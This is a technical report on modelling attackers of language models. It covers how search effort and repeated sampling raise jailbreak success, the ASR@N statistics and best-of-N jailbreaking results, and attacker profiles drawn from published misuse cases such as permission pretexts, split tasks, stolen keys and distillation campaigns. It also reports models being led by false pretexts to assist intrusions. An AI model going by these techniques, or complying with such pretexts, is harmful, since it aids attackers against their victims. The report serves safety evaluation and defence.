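# Search effort and sampling effort in modelling attackers of language models

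## The two ways to spend effort on a guarded model

A large language model is a program that writes text in reply to a request. The companies that run the best-known models train them to decline harmful requests, such as those for help with a weapon, a fraud or a computer intrusion, and many add further safeguards around the model. Someone who wants the harmful answer anyway, whom security researchers call an attacker, can look for a better way to ask or can ask many times. An attacker model describes the resources attackers have and how they are likely to use them. Developers need one because a system that looks safe against a person who asks once can look unsafe against a person who asks a thousand times, or who first works for a week on the wording.

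Search effort is the time, money, skill or computing power an attacker uses to find a prompt (the text given to the model) that works more often. Sampling effort is the number of attempts the attacker makes with a given prompt, or with random variations of it.

### Why asking again can work

A language model writes one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. At each step it computes a probability for every possible next token, and the software picks one. Beyer, Scholten and colleagues (2025), in *Sampling-Aware Adversarial Attacks Against Large Language Models*, therefore treat a model as a probability distribution over whole answers. Each request has many possible answers, most of them refusals if the training has worked, and each attempt draws one. A setting called temperature controls how much the draws vary. At temperature 0 the software always picks the most likely token, which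 researchers call greedy decoding, so the answer should be the same every time.

*The Instability of Safety* (Larsen, 2025) measured how much refusals vary. Larsen gave 876 harmful prompts to four small open models, 20 times each, using four temperatures and five random seeds (the numbers that start the random draw). A second model labelled every answer as a refusal, a partial answer or full compliance. Depending on the model, between 18% and 28% of the prompts got different labels across runs. Even at temperature 0, about 5% to 12% of prompts changed label, which Larsen attributes to tiny arithmetic differences in the hardware and noise in the labelling. The changes often involved milder requests. On the one model that Larsen broke down by topic, labels were by far the least stable for requests for copyrighted text and hardly changed for requests about self-harm.

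Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) used many more repetitions in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*. They sent 313 plainly worded harmful requests to five open models, 10,000 times each, with the same wording and settings throughout. With a single greedy answer per request, Llama-3.1-8B gave harmful answers to 1.6% of the requests. Over 10,000 draws, it gave at least one harmful answer to 74% of them. For Olmo-3-7B, the share rose from 0.3% to 17.9%, so some models refuse much more consistently than others. Both studies used small models with public weights, and neither shows how often a large, monitored commercial model would give a harmful answer.

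### Counting successes

A jailbreak is an input that gets a model to give an answer its safeguards exist to prevent. An attempt is one request to the model and the model's answer. The judge is the person or model that decides whether an answer counts as harmful. The per-attempt success probability, p, is the chance that a single attempt on a given request yields a harmful answer. The attack success rate at N, or ASR@N, is the share of harmful requests in a test set that the model answers at least once in N attempts. Because ASR@N counts requests rather than answers, a model can have an ASR@100 of 50% even if at least 99% of its answers are refusals.

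Published papers use these words in other senses, so their figures need checking before anyone compares them. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum et al., 2025) uses "attempt" only for a whole project of more than two weeks in which someone tries to cause large-scale harm. *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* (Franco, 2026) counts an entire automated search against one request as one attempt.

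The choice of judge matters as much as the wording of the request. In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) sent 50 unchanged requests to Llama 2-7B, 100 times each. ASR@100 was 100% with a crude judge that counted any answer without a stock refusal phrase as a success, 50% with a judge model that also scored how specific and convincing each answer was, and about 42% in an informal reading by hand. Some of the answers that passed the crude test were incoherent. Strong judge models also disagree with each other. Franco had five of them review the same 6,840 suspected jailbreaks. The most lenient confirmed 20% as harmful, and the other four confirmed between 58% and 67%. Franco counts only the answers that at least four of the five judged harmful.

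The effect of repetition follows from a short calculation. Suppose that p stays fixed for a given request and that each attempt is independent of the others. One attempt fails with probability 1 − p, and N attempts all fail with probability (1 − p)^N. Hence

P(at least one success in N attempts) = 1 − (1 − p)^N

If a model refuses 999 times in 1,000, each attempt succeeds with probability p = 0.001. The chance of at least one success is 9.5% after 100 attempts, 63% after 1,000, and 95% after 3,000. For N attempts, this chance is close to N times p while that product is small, but N times p overstates it as the product approaches 1. Angell and colleagues apply this approximation to a million queries a day, each with a one-in-a-million risk. Such a system produces one harmful answer a day on average, but the chance of at least one on a particular day is 63%, because some days bring several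 and others none.

The same assumptions give E, the expected number of attempts needed for a success. The attacker makes one attempt and, with probability 1 − p, is then back at the start, so E = 1 + (1 − p)E, which gives E = 1/p. For p = 0.001 that is 1,000 attempts. The number varies widely: half of all attackers would succeed within 693 attempts, while 37% would still have nothing after 1,000. If each attempt costs c, a success costs c/p on average. The wait need not be long in hours, because attackers can send many attempts in parallel, as Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*.

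Both assumptions can fail. Requests differ in difficulty, so Feng and colleagues give each request its own p. Putting an average p into the formula therefore overestimates the success rate for a test set. Suppose half the requests in a set have p = 0.002 and the model never answers the other half. The average p is 0.001, for which the formula gives 63% at 1,000 attempts, but the true ASR@1,000 is 43%. Attempts may also depend on one another. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of failures in safety testing, distinguishes near-duplicate attempts, independent random variations and attacks that adapt to the replies, each of which gives a different curve. At temperature 0, sending an identical prompt many times is close to making a single attempt.

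The judge's mistakes accumulate in the same way. A judge that wrongly flags one harmless answer in 1,000 as harmful will report at least one false success in 63% of runs of 1,000 harmless answers. Nguyen and colleagues therefore advise evaluators to validate the whole procedure, including the step that picks the worst answer out of many.

### What each kind of effort buys

Search raises p, the chance that an attempt succeeds. A prompt that increases it from 0.001 to 0.1 cuts the average number of attempts per useful answer from 1,000 to 10. The attacker does most of the work of finding that prompt before getting the first useful answer, and this work does not grow with the number of answers wanted, provided that the prompt works for all of them. Sampling takes little effort to start, but each additional answer requires more attempts. At p = 0.001, ten answers take 10,000 attempts on average,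 and an eleventh takes another 1,000.

Beyer and colleagues treat this as a single budget that the attacker divides between improving the prompt and drawing answers from it. In their tests of five automated search methods, one improvement step took between 35 and 392 times as much computing as drawing one more answer. Search does not guarantee a higher p, however. When they compared the prompts from each stage of a search with the starting prompt, only one method consistently found better prompts, and a second did so to a lesser extent. They suspect that some methods succeed largely because each search step also draws a new answer. An evaluator who counts all of that computing as search will overestimate what search achieved.

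Search is a fixed cost only to the extent that attackers can reuse what it finds. If a prompt works for only one request, the whole cost of finding it falls on that request. A universal jailbreak spreads the cost because it works on most harmful requests in a domain. *AI Security Leaderboard*, a FAR.AI study by Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026), counts a jailbreak as universal if it works on more than 75% of the requests in a domain, and estimates the cost of finding one at about $58 and $278 for the two weakest of four commercial models. Attackers can also share what they find. Timm and colleagues drew most of their building blocks from published papers, code repositories and online forums, so a newcomer can start from other people's searches. Because companies patch prompts that circulate widely, they expected word-for-word copies to work less well. Attackers therefore have to search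 again from time to time.

Random augmentation lies between search and repeated sampling. An augmentation is a random surface change to a request that leaves its meaning readable. *Best-of-N Jailbreaking* (Hughes, Price and colleagues, 2024) introduced the best-of-N method, in which the attacker makes N attempts, each with a fresh augmentation, and keeps any that succeeds. The prompt changes every time, as in a search, but the changes don't depend on earlier replies. The formula for repeated attempts still applies to a single request, where p is now the average over all the variations.

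That average can be much higher than the p of the original wording. Angell and colleagues had a language model reword 309 harmful requests 25 times each, without trying to get round the safeguards, and found that p varied by several orders of magnitude. For one request, the estimated p on Phi-4 was about one in a million with the original wording and 0.19 with the most dangerous rewording. A few wordings with a high p can account for most of the average, and an attacker who varies the prompt will find them without needing to know in advance which they are.

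An attacker who keeps a wording because it worked has moved from sampling to some search, with little effort and almost by accident. Hughes and colleagues reused prompts that had succeeded once and found that, on average, text prompts succeeded again only about 30% of the time and audio prompts 15%. These prompts are unreliable compared with a universal jailbreak, but they work far better than a plain request. On Claude 3.5 Sonnet, reused text prompts succeeded 46% of the time, while a single plain request worked for 0.6% of the test set.

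Some evidence from 2026 suggests that learning from the replies matters against the strongest models. Franco tried fixed disguises, which take no account of the model's replies, on two Anthropic models in nearly 47,000 attempts each, and the judges confirmed at most 0.17% as jailbreaks. An automated search that revised its prompts based on the replies got confirmed harmful answers to 5.0% to 8.8% of requests across three models. The comparison favours the search because it had several tries at each request. Franco also did not test thousands of random variations of the same request, so the results don't show how well sampling at that scale would do against those models.

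### The defences, and what an attacker model is for

A developer has four main defences to set against these efforts.

- Refusal training is training that makes the model itself decline harmful requests.
- Output monitoring is a separate check on the model's answers that blocks or flags harmful ones.
- A rate limit caps the number of requests that an account can send in a given time.
- An account ban closes an account after suspicious requests, so that the attacker must get another.

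An attacker model helps developers decide how many attempts to test. Anthropic, for example, gives its internal best-of-N attacker 100 attempts per environment when it tests for prompt injection, an attack that hides instructions in web pages or other material the model reads. Whether 100 is enough depends on which attackers the developer is worried about. If each attempt at a request independently has a 0.0001 chance of success, a test of 100 attempts will miss the problem 99 times in 100, while an attacker who can make 10,000 attempts has a 63% chance of success. *EvalSafetyGap* recommends that evaluators fix a series of attempt budgets before they begin, so that nobody can choose the one with the best results afterwards.

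The distinction between search and sampling also matters when developers decide where to spend money on safeguards. *Risk Under Pressure* (Ehghaghi, Ecsedi and colleagues, 2026) describes two models, one that complies on the first attempt and one that resists until the tenth. Both have a 100% attack success rate on a test that allows ten attempts, although the second takes ten times the effort to break. Computer security has long used the term "work factor" for the effort a break-in requires. Ehghaghi and colleagues argue that developers should aim to raise it high enough to deter realistic attackers, since perfect robustness is out of reach. By that standard, a defence's value is the effort it adds for an attacker, and the same defence may add a lot for someone who relies on sampling but little for someone who already has a reliable prompt.

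The last decision is whether to release the model. In the procedure that Clymer and colleagues set out, paid testers try to get round the safeguards, and the developer records how many harmful requests each tester has fulfilled after a given amount of time. The developer adds the delay that bans would have caused and compares the total with the time that would-be offenders are willing to spend. It then estimates the remaining risk, and this estimate can be no more accurate than the assumptions about the offenders. If the estimate exceeds a threshold set in advance, the developer does not release the model.

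An evaluator therefore starts by describing the attackers, with help from records of real misuse. The evaluator then measures how much repeated attempts and better prompts each help an attacker, extends the results to budgets too large to test, and predicts how each type of attacker will divide a budget. All of this must come before estimating how each defence would change that division and deciding which safeguards to build and whether to release the model.

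## Describing the attackers from misuse reports

An attacker profile describes one type of attacker by what they have, what they want and what they stand to lose. A usable profile has eight fields:

- Money is what the attacker can spend on access to the model, on tools and on help.
- Time is the hours the attacker can work and how soon the answers must arrive.
- Skill covers both getting an answer out of the model and putting it to use.
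- The number of accounts includes how quickly the attacker can replace the ones a provider closes.
- Answers needed is the number of different harmful answers the plan requires.
- Reliability needed is the share of those answers that must be correct.
- The cost of being caught is what the attacker loses when a provider closes an account or goes to the police.
- Access to other models is what the attacker could use instead, and how much worse it would be.

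Money, time and accounts together limit the number of attempts. Skill affects how quickly a search raises p, and an attacker who needs more answers can spread the effort of that search over more of them.

Three types of attacker cover most published cases. Hobbyists work alone, with ordinary accounts and little money. API abusers make heavy use of stolen, fraudulent or resold access to an application programming interface (API), the channel through which software sends requests to a model. Well-resourced groups, such as intelligence services, large companies and some armed movements, have staff and organisation. The types overlap, since a large company can also buy fraudulent accounts.

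### How attackers got past the safeguards

The most detailed record of hackers' own prompts comes from Cisco Talos, Cisco's threat research group, which in August 2026 described prompt logs and other files from attackers' machines. According to Axios' *Hackers' AI chat logs reveal evolving tactics* (2026), the hackers had accidentally exposed these files online and had mostly used closed models, which a company runs on its own servers.

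Talos found that the attackers mostly claimed to have permission, for instance by saying they owned the system they were attacking, and the model complied. It found no sophisticated disguises. These attackers needed neither search nor sampling, because one excuse was enough. One fraudster saved the claim so that it carried over to later sessions.

A group that Anthropic linked to the Chinese state did much the same. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes how the group misused Claude, the company's model. According to a summary by the law firm Paul, Weiss, *Anthropic disrupts first documented case of large scale AI orchestrated cyberattack*, the group led Claude to believe it was doing defensive tests for a security firm. Claude then carried out 80 to 90% of the operation, which targeted about 30 organisations. Nothing in that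 summary suggests that the group searched for long to find the wording or repeatedly retried a refused request.

Antonia Juelich of the University of Cambridge heard of similar pretexts from former members of Boko Haram, the Nigerian jihadist group. The university published her study on 10 July 2026, according to ASIS International's *Terrorist Groups Use AI as a Battle Consultant* (2026). Members disguised dangerous requests as legitimate projects, according to Arise News' *Boko Haram Used AI Chatbots To Build Bombs, Plan Attacks*. The Islamic State has offered training in prompt writing and jailbreaks since 2023 and has taught Boko Haram commanders, according to The Decoder's *Terrorist groups are using every major AI chatbot for attack planning*. Attackers trained this way use the results of someone else's search for methods that work, and nobody has published how much effort that search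 took.

In other cases the requests gave the model little reason to refuse. Anthropic's September report *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes a studio whose dating apps ran more than 4,700 invented personas on Claude while advertising the service as fully human. The studio's instructions read like those of an ordinary role-playing product, and Claude stayed in character in nearly every exchange Anthropic sampled. Other attackers split a task into parts that each looked harmless. Talos found almost no sign of refusals in the records of one hacking toolkit that worked this way.

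When a model did refuse, attackers often switched to another. A Spanish-speaking hacker in the Talos files spent a long time trying to persuade one model to probe apps on the messaging service Telegram, then turned to an uncensored model, which did the work. Anthropic found a platform for life-science researchers whose developer used a competitor's model for the biology requests that Claude would refuse. The Chinese developer Zhipu gave up trying to copy the hacking skills of Anthropic's Fable model. Its staff moved to an older Claude model and another company's model because they judged those models' safeguards to be weaker.

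Some attackers accepted less than they had asked for. A Russian-speaking operator who ran propaganda through a radio station in the Central African Republic asked Claude to name real people as militants. Claude refused, and the operator used anonymous sources in the stories instead.

Anthropic's September report also contains the clearest published case of search. An AI lab tried to extract the reasoning that Claude produces before its answer, which Anthropic protects so that competitors cannot train on it. The lab sent more than 12,000 requests, each using a different technique. The safeguards stopped the vast majority, and the lab then ran a larger campaign with the techniques that had worked. Because the lab tried each technique only once in its search, it had a 90% chance of missing any technique that works one time in ten, and some of its hits may have been luck. Anthropic does not give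 the number of successes, so outsiders cannot estimate p. The length of the search is still useful to evaluators. The lab made more than 100 times as many attempts as Anthropic's own best-of-N tests for prompt injection allow per environment, although against a different safeguard.

None of these reports describes a clear case of sampling. The closest is in the Talos files, where a novice was building a tool to knock websites offline by flooding them with traffic. After the model had written the basic tool, its replies began to include objections. The novice kept asking but also argued with the objections, so the attempts were not independent draws from one prompt. Talos does not count the attempts.

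### Large volumes are not the same as repeated attempts

The largest numbers in the reports come from distillation, which means training one model on the answers of a stronger one. AI companies routinely do this with their own models. In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026), Anthropic accuses three Chinese companies of distilling Claude without permission, using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts and more than 16 million exchanges. MiniMax accounted for over 13 million of the exchanges, Moonshot for over 3.4 million and DeepSeek for over 150,000. By September, Anthropic had also attributed over 151 million exchanges between May and July 2026 to Alibaba.

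Alibaba added a fixed prompt to each of 151 million requests to make Claude write out its reasoning. By this report's definition, that is an enormous sampling effort. However, the requests covered many kinds of task, and the company wanted an answer to each. If the prompt worked nearly every time, it produced nearly 151 million answers. If it worked one time in ten, it produced about 15 million. Anthropic does not say which is closer. The total therefore shows that Alibaba could send a very large number of requests and wanted a very large number of answers, but not that it would have tried one refused request a million times.

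Smaller counts need similar care. One operator in the Talos files had an AI tool try about 1.9 million passwords against a website, and none worked. The repeated attempts were aimed at the website, not at the model, which had agreed to help.

### Does money decide the method?

The cases give little support to the idea that richer attackers search and poorer ones sample, which would let an evaluator infer an attacker's method from its budget. The lab that tried 12,000 techniques fits this pattern, and the novice who kept arguing fits it loosely. But the state-backed spies and many of the amateurs in the Talos files all relied on pretexts that cost almost nothing. The well-funded company Zhipu and the lone hacker on Telegram both responded to refusals by switching models.

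How strongly the model resists seems to explain more. A request to probe a website for weaknesses may come from a criminal or from a security tester hired by the owner, and companies want to serve the tester. An attacker with a plausible excuse can therefore have a high p from the start. If the excuse works half the time, the attacker needs two attempts on average and has no reason to search. Cisco Talos, whose files came from this kind of work, concluded that safeguards "did not provide much protection".

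Anthropic reports much firmer resistance in the areas of biology that its filters are designed to block. A researcher working on dangerous strains of bird flu used only the company's weakest models, because the filters blocked such work on the stronger ones. Anthropic says that the labs seeking Claude's reasoning developed new techniques as the company's countermeasures improved. Those labs wanted millions of answers, which made searching for new techniques worth the effort.

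A handful of cases suggest that when a model resists, attackers who need many answers turn to search, while many others switch to a different model. This inference needs testing against the later estimates of how attackers divide a budget. It also implies that the profile should name the kind of request as well as the kind of person, since the same hobbyist may need one attempt for a port scanner and thousands for a pathogen.

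### Evidence for each field

An attacker's skill at getting past a model's refusals, which is what changes p, should be treated separately from their skill at using the model's help. Talos concluded that an attacker's existing skill largely determines what AI can do for them. But Anthropic studied 832 accounts that it had banned for cyber misuse between March 2025 and March 2026, and found that the line between low-risk and high-risk actors now depends more on orchestration, meaning how well they organise AI agents and tools into an operation, than on technical skill. Both findings concern what attackers do with a model's help, so neither measures their skill at getting past refusals.

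Timm and colleagues come closer to measuring that. They tried 1,000 random combinations of known techniques and 500 combinations that experts had steered. On Grok 4.5, 6% of the random combinations and 77% of the expert ones were universal jailbreaks, compared with 2% and 46% on Gemini 3.1 Pro. Expertise thus saved a great deal of effort on these weaker models. Neither approach found any universal jailbreaks on Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, so the test could not show what expertise is worth on stronger models. Juelich's evidence of training suggests that an organisation can also teach this skill to members who would not have acquired it alone.

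Attackers' spending is hard to observe, but some reports contain hints. An apparent beginner in the Talos files kept telling the model to "use minimum tokens", which suggests they were watching the bill or a usage limit. An article on extremists and chatbots by DW, the German broadcaster, mentions shared payment for ChatGPT subscriptions. Attackers who steal an API key, the code that identifies a paying customer's software, pay nothing for each further attempt until someone cancels the key, because the victim is billed. Anthropic describes one political hacker who ran a campaign for a month entirely on stolen keys, and criminals who used a single stolen key for about three weeks.

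Others buy access from illegal resellers. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre reported a marked rise in AI-assisted attacks since September 2026 (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*). It attributed the attackers' lower costs largely to freely available hacking frameworks "combined with cheap, capable open models or illegal API resellers". The centre does not report on jailbreaks, so this is evidence about money and access, not search or sampling. Resellers may also misstate which model they provide. Anthropic found one that advertised cheap Claude access but secretly passed requests to a different model, so its customers would have been wrong about which safeguards they faced.

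The number of accounts is the best-documented field for the largest operations. In February Anthropic described one reseller network that ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once. The September report links 273 accounts to Zhipu's campaign over ten days, more than 1,500 to Xiaomi and 5,380 to Moonshot. Alibaba's campaign peaked at nearly 3 million exchanges a day from more than 3,500 accounts, or roughly 850 per account. An evaluator can use that as a rough figure for how much traffic a fraudulent account can send. The figure is probably too high for accounts that send openly dangerous requests, because most distillation requests look innocent individually.

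The reported projects vary widely in length. One customer of a reseller drafted a grant application on pox viruses with Claude in about an hour. A criminal group attacked roughly thirty AI companies in about four days, and the bird flu researcher exchanged thousands of messages with Claude over several weeks. These figures cover whole projects. Reports rarely separate out the time spent getting past safeguards, which is the part an evaluator needs.

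The number of answers varies even more. A 16-year-old in Finland wrote a manifesto with ChatGPT's help before stabbing classmates in May 2025, DW reports, and may have wanted only that document from the model. The dating-app studio used Claude for about 2.36 million messages in two weeks. No report lists the separate answers an attacker needed for a plan of intermediate complexity, such as building a device from instructions.

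Evidence on reliability is mostly indirect. Attackers can tolerate poor results. A bulk-mail operator in the Talos files carried on even though the messages failed a standard authentication check every day in the recorded period. Companies that copy a model can discard bad answers, and Zhipu used Claude itself to clean and grade the material. Someone who follows instructions for explosives has no such easy check, and a mistake could kill them. Such a person would probably want several consistent answers or a second source, but the published accounts of Juelich's interviews do not cover what the fighters required.

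Attackers who are caught may lose an account or, more seriously, be identified. A stolen key helps hide the attacker, since the activity first appears to the provider to be the key owner's. Losing an account is a routine setback for some attackers. When Anthropic banned Alibaba's first pool of nearly 5,000 accounts, the company quickly moved its traffic to a second, and the developer of the biology platform was back within days of a ban. Identification can reach individuals, and Anthropic says that it traced some accounts to specific researchers at DeepSeek. Boko Haram's members also had reason to fear being identified. Chow (2026) reports in *Boko Haram exploited US and Chinese AI chatbots for attacks* that foreign operatives trained them on laptops with encryption and software for hiding an internet connection's origin.

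Almost everyone has access to other models. Boko Haram used six chatbots from different companies. Timm and colleagues found that the cost of breaking leading models differed more than a hundredfold, so an attacker who is refused by one model has good reason to try others. The profile should therefore focus on how much the attacker loses by switching. Anthropic judged that its weakest models gave the bird flu researcher mainly clerical help, far less than a stronger model would have given. That is a company's assessment of its own product, and outsiders have no comparable measurement for most kinds of misuse. Some attackers also want a stronger model than the public can get. The group that attacked thirty AI companies tried more than a dozen ways to reach an unreleased version of Claude, and all failed.

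### The three profiles

The table combines this evidence. Each entry is labelled "reported" if at least one published case supports it, "inferred" if it follows from what attackers did, and "guess" if no case settles it.

| Field | Hobbyist | API abuser | Well-resourced group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Money | An ordinary or shared subscription (reported); total spending (guess) | Almost nothing per attempt while a stolen key works (inferred) | Enough for staff and, in companies, thousands of accounts (reported); total spending (guess) |
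| Time | Hours to weeks (guess) | Weeks to a month on stolen keys (reported) | Months, with training that lasts longer (reported) |
| Skill at getting answers | Simple excuses (reported); jailbreaks copied from others (inferred) | Simple excuses and ready-made tools (reported) | From simple excuses to a search over 12,000 techniques (reported) |
| Accounts | One to five (guess) | From one stolen key to a share of a reseller's thousands (reported) | Hundreds to over 5,000 for companies (reported); a handful to dozens for armed groups (guess) |
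| Answers needed | One to a few hundred (guess) | Dozens for an intrusion (guess); millions for automated fraud (reported) | Dozens for an attack plan (guess); millions for copying a model (reported) |
| Reliability needed | Low for simple tools (inferred); high for dangerous materials (guess) | Low where failures are cheap to replace (inferred) | Low for copying a model (inferred); high for weapons (guess) |
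| Cost of being caught | Loss of an account, possible arrest (guess) | Low per account (inferred); arrest or exposure (guess) | Low per account, high if identification leads to arrest or sanctions (inferred) |
| Access to other models | Rival chatbots and open models (reported) | The same, often through one reseller (inferred) | The same, plus their own models if they are AI companies (reported) |

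The columns are starting points, and an evaluator should split one whenever its cases need different tests. Alibaba and Boko Haram both count as well-resourced, but Alibaba wanted millions of harmless-looking answers, so a test for that kind of attacker should measure the cost per answer at high volume. Boko Haram wanted a small number of dangerous answers, so the test should measure how long a trained and persistent group needs to get any usable answer.

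### What the reports leave out

Companies can only describe the attackers they have noticed. Anthropic says that its September cases "aren't typical misuse" and that it chose the most notable and novel ones. Its study of 832 accounts covers a broader group, but includes only accounts it had banned. Talos's sample is skewed the other way, toward attackers careless enough to leave their files in the open.

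Attackers who send more requests are also more likely to be detected. Suppose each request has a 1 in 1,000 chance of setting off an investigation. Someone who sends only 10 requests, perhaps because their first excuse worked, has a 1% chance of appearing in the provider's records, while someone who sends 10,000 is almost certain to appear. If the two kinds of attacker were equally common, about 99 of every 100 in the records would be heavy users. Real detection systems look for repetitive patterns as well as single requests, which raises the heavy users' share further.

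Misuse reports also leave out failures. To estimate p, an evaluator needs the number of attempts as well as the number of successes, and companies seldom publish either for a given request. Talos says that most actors got the model to comply, but it does not report how many requests the models refused. Case studies omit the people who asked once, were refused and gave up, although they may be the largest group.

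Each provider also sees only the activity on its own platform. A refused biology request looks like a success for the safeguards in Anthropic's logs, but one developer's platform passed such requests to a competitor of Anthropic, so the user may have had an answer moments later. Anthropic learned of this arrangement because the developer had also used Claude to write the code for it. Without that evidence, a provider would record the attacker as having given up.

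Interviews can follow a person across platforms, but they have other weaknesses. Juelich interviewed 27 former members, including mid-level commanders and technical specialists. ADF Magazine notes that they were last involved with the groups in 2024, so they were describing older models and safeguards. Juelich writes that users got round "some safeguards", which leaves open how often their attempts failed. The interviews are stronger evidence about organisation, such as the training and the two dedicated AI units, than about success rates. In a statement quoted in HSToday's *ISIS-Backed Terror Group Using Major AI Tools to Plan Attacks*, Juelich calls on companies to test their systems against trained groups that "share methods, switch accounts and keep coming back", which would supply some of the missing data on success rates.

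Finally, the companies have interests in what they report. In its distillation reports, Anthropic accuses commercial rivals, and in the one from February it also argues for export controls on chips. But OpenAI also told a US House committee that DeepSeek employees had found ways around its access restrictions, according to Just Security, and Google published its own tracker of such copying in 2026. Several companies therefore support the broad pattern, but the exact counts come only from Anthropic.

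### Using a range where the evidence runs out

The least certain entry for all three types of attacker is the number of times an attacker will retry a refused request before changing the prompt, changing the model or giving up. The reliability attackers need and how much they would mind being identified are also largely guesses, as are most of the entries for the hobbyist. For each of these, the evaluator should record a low, a middle and a high value, with the reason for each, and carry all three through the calculation.

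A safety team that plans around only the middle estimate of the number of attempts can underestimate the risk. If p is 0.001 and a hobbyist makes 10, 100 or 1,000 attempts, the chance of at least one success is 1%, 9.5% or 63% respectively. If the evaluator considers the three equally likely, the average chance is about 25%, more than double the figure for 100 attempts. The average is higher because the most persistent hobbyists account for most of the successes.

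Some fields should be varied together. A hobbyist who gets a stolen key gains money, capacity and cover at once, so the high value for attempts should be paired with a low penalty for being caught. Varying each field separately would produce attackers who are unlikely to exist, such as someone with thousands of disposable accounts who stops at the first warning. It is simpler to write two or three complete versions of each profile and run every calculation on all of them.

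The range also shows which guesses are worth refining. If p were 0.00001, the same 10 to 1,000 attempts would give a chance of success between 0.01% and 1%, and a team that could accept a risk of 5% would not need a better estimate of the hobbyist's patience. At p = 0.001, whether the risk is acceptable depends almost entirely on that patience. A provider could then narrow the range from its own logs by counting, for every refused request in a dangerous category, how often the same user asked again and whether the wording changed. The count should include users who were never banned, since they are missing from the published cases. The provider still could not tell users who gave up from those who took the request to another company's model.

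## Measuring success under repeated sampling

An evaluator can measure how much an attacker would gain from persistence by sending each harmful request many times and counting the harmful answers. The evaluator chooses a set of requests, fixes the number of attempts for each, records every outcome, and uses these records to estimate ASR@N.

### Running the test

The requests should match the attacker profile, so a team worried about weapons needs requests about weapons. Public sets such as HarmBench, a collection of harmful requests written for safety tests, allow comparison with published results but mix many kinds of harm, and easy requests with hard ones. Hughes and colleagues ranked HarmBench requests by the number of attempts each took and found similar rankings on most models, with correlations typically between 0.6 and 0.8 (1 would mean an identical order). An ASR therefore depends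 heavily on which requests the evaluator picked. It also varies by chance. If the true ASR is 50%, a random sample of 100 requests has a margin of error of about 10 percentage points either way.

The number of attempts limits what the test can rule out. If a model refuses a request 100 times out of 100, the evaluator can be 95% confident only that p is below about 3%. If p is 3%, an attacker who makes another 100 attempts has a 95% chance of succeeding at least once.

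For every attempt, the evaluator should keep the prompt, the settings, the answer and the judge's verdict. Nguyen and colleagues recommend also sending the unmodified requests as many times as the attack sends variations, to separate the effect of the changes from the effect of repetition. Failed calls to the judge need their own label. *Depth, Not Breadth* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) warns that the HarmBench scoring software counts an answer as safe when the call to the judge fails, so an outage lowers the ASR without producing an error.

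Suppose the evaluator has stored M attempts at one request and k of them succeeded. The chance that N of those attempts, drawn at random, include at least one success is

1 − C(M − k, N) / C(M, N)

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. The top of the fraction counts the selections that contain only failures, and the bottom counts all selections. With 2 successes in 100 attempts and N = 10, the fraction is (90 × 89)/(100 × 99), so the estimate is 19%. If there are fewer than N failures, every selection contains a success and the estimate is 100%. The average over all requests is ASR@N. Because each request keeps its own k, this avoids the error of putting an average p into the formula for repeated attempts.

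When N equals M, the estimate for a request can only be 0 or 100%, depending on whether the test produced any successes. M should therefore be several times the largest N of interest. For N greater than M, the formula does not apply, and the evaluator has to fit a curve and extrapolate.

The evaluator must also fix M in advance. If they instead stop at the first success, as a real attacker would, and record one success among however many attempts it took, the estimate will be too high on average. The success always comes last in such a run, but drawing attempts at random treats it as if it could have come earlier. For a request with p = 0.001, the estimated chance of at least one success in 100 attempts averages 28%, when the true chance is 9.5%.

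The formula describes an attacker's chances only if the attempts differ from one another. Zhang and colleagues discovered that, in one part of their experiment, the 100 stored attempts were in effect one attempt copied 100 times, because the prompt never changed and the model ran at temperature 0 with a fixed seed. Nobody could have noticed this by reading the answers, since each was a genuine reply. They repeated the experiment at temperature 1 and now recommend dividing the number of different answers to each request by the number of attempts as a check. The median of this ratio was between 0.97 and 1.00 in their main tests after the repair. A low ratio is a reason to investigate but does not prove a fault, because a filter returns the same standard refusal every time it blocks an attempt.

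ASR@N can also hide how quickly successes come. On two small open models without extra defences, Zhang and colleagues broke 95 and 96 of 100 requests within 100 attempts using a fixed disguise, and 89 and 92 using random character changes. These success rates are close, but the median request took fewer than 2 attempts with the disguise and at least 11 with the random changes. The stored data can also be used to estimate this speed. If k of a request's M attempts succeeded, the expected position of the first success in a random ordering is (M + 1)/(k + 1).

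### The original best-of-N experiment

Hughes and colleagues ran the founding experiment in December 2024, using 159 direct requests for something harmful from HarmBench. For each attempt, they made fresh random changes to the request's characters, sent it at temperature 1, and had GPT-4o judge the answer. They stopped working on a request when GPT-4o flagged a success or after 10,000 attempts. They read all the flagged answers themselves.

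After 10,000 attempts, the attack success rate (ASR) was 89% on GPT-4o and 78% on Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The ASR on Claude 3.5 Sonnet was already 41% after 100 attempts, and a run of 100 attempts per request on GPT-4o reached 50% and cost $9. Successes came later on the Gemini models, with only 22% to 30% of eventual successes in the first 100 attempts, compared with 53% to 71% for the Claude and GPT models.

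The figures for 100 attempts may be somewhat too high, because Hughes and colleagues estimated results for smaller budgets by reshuffling runs that had stopped at a success, which introduces the bias described above. The figures for 10,000 attempts don't have this problem. Newer models have long since replaced all those tested, so the percentages are not a guide to current systems.

Repetition alone explains only part of these results. With 500 attempts per request, random changes produced ASRs between 24% and 68% on the strongest model from each of three companies, while 500 copies of the plain request produced between about 3% and 19%. At temperature 0, plain repetition gained almost nothing, but the random changes still worked. Their ASR on text was lower than at temperature 1 by between 0.7 points (Claude 3 Opus) and 27.7 points (Gemini 1.5 Pro). For most models, then, the useful variety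 came mainly from the prompts rather than from random token choice. An evaluator who only repeats plain requests will therefore underestimate the success rate of an attacker who can write a short script to vary them.

A prompt that succeeds once often fails when it is sent again, which matters to attackers who want a second answer to check the first. At the overall repeat rate of 20% that Hughes and colleagues report, an attacker needs five more attempts on average to get a second answer, even if the first took thousands. They measured this rate by sending each successful prompt 100 more times, and an evaluator can do the same with little extra effort.

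### False successes

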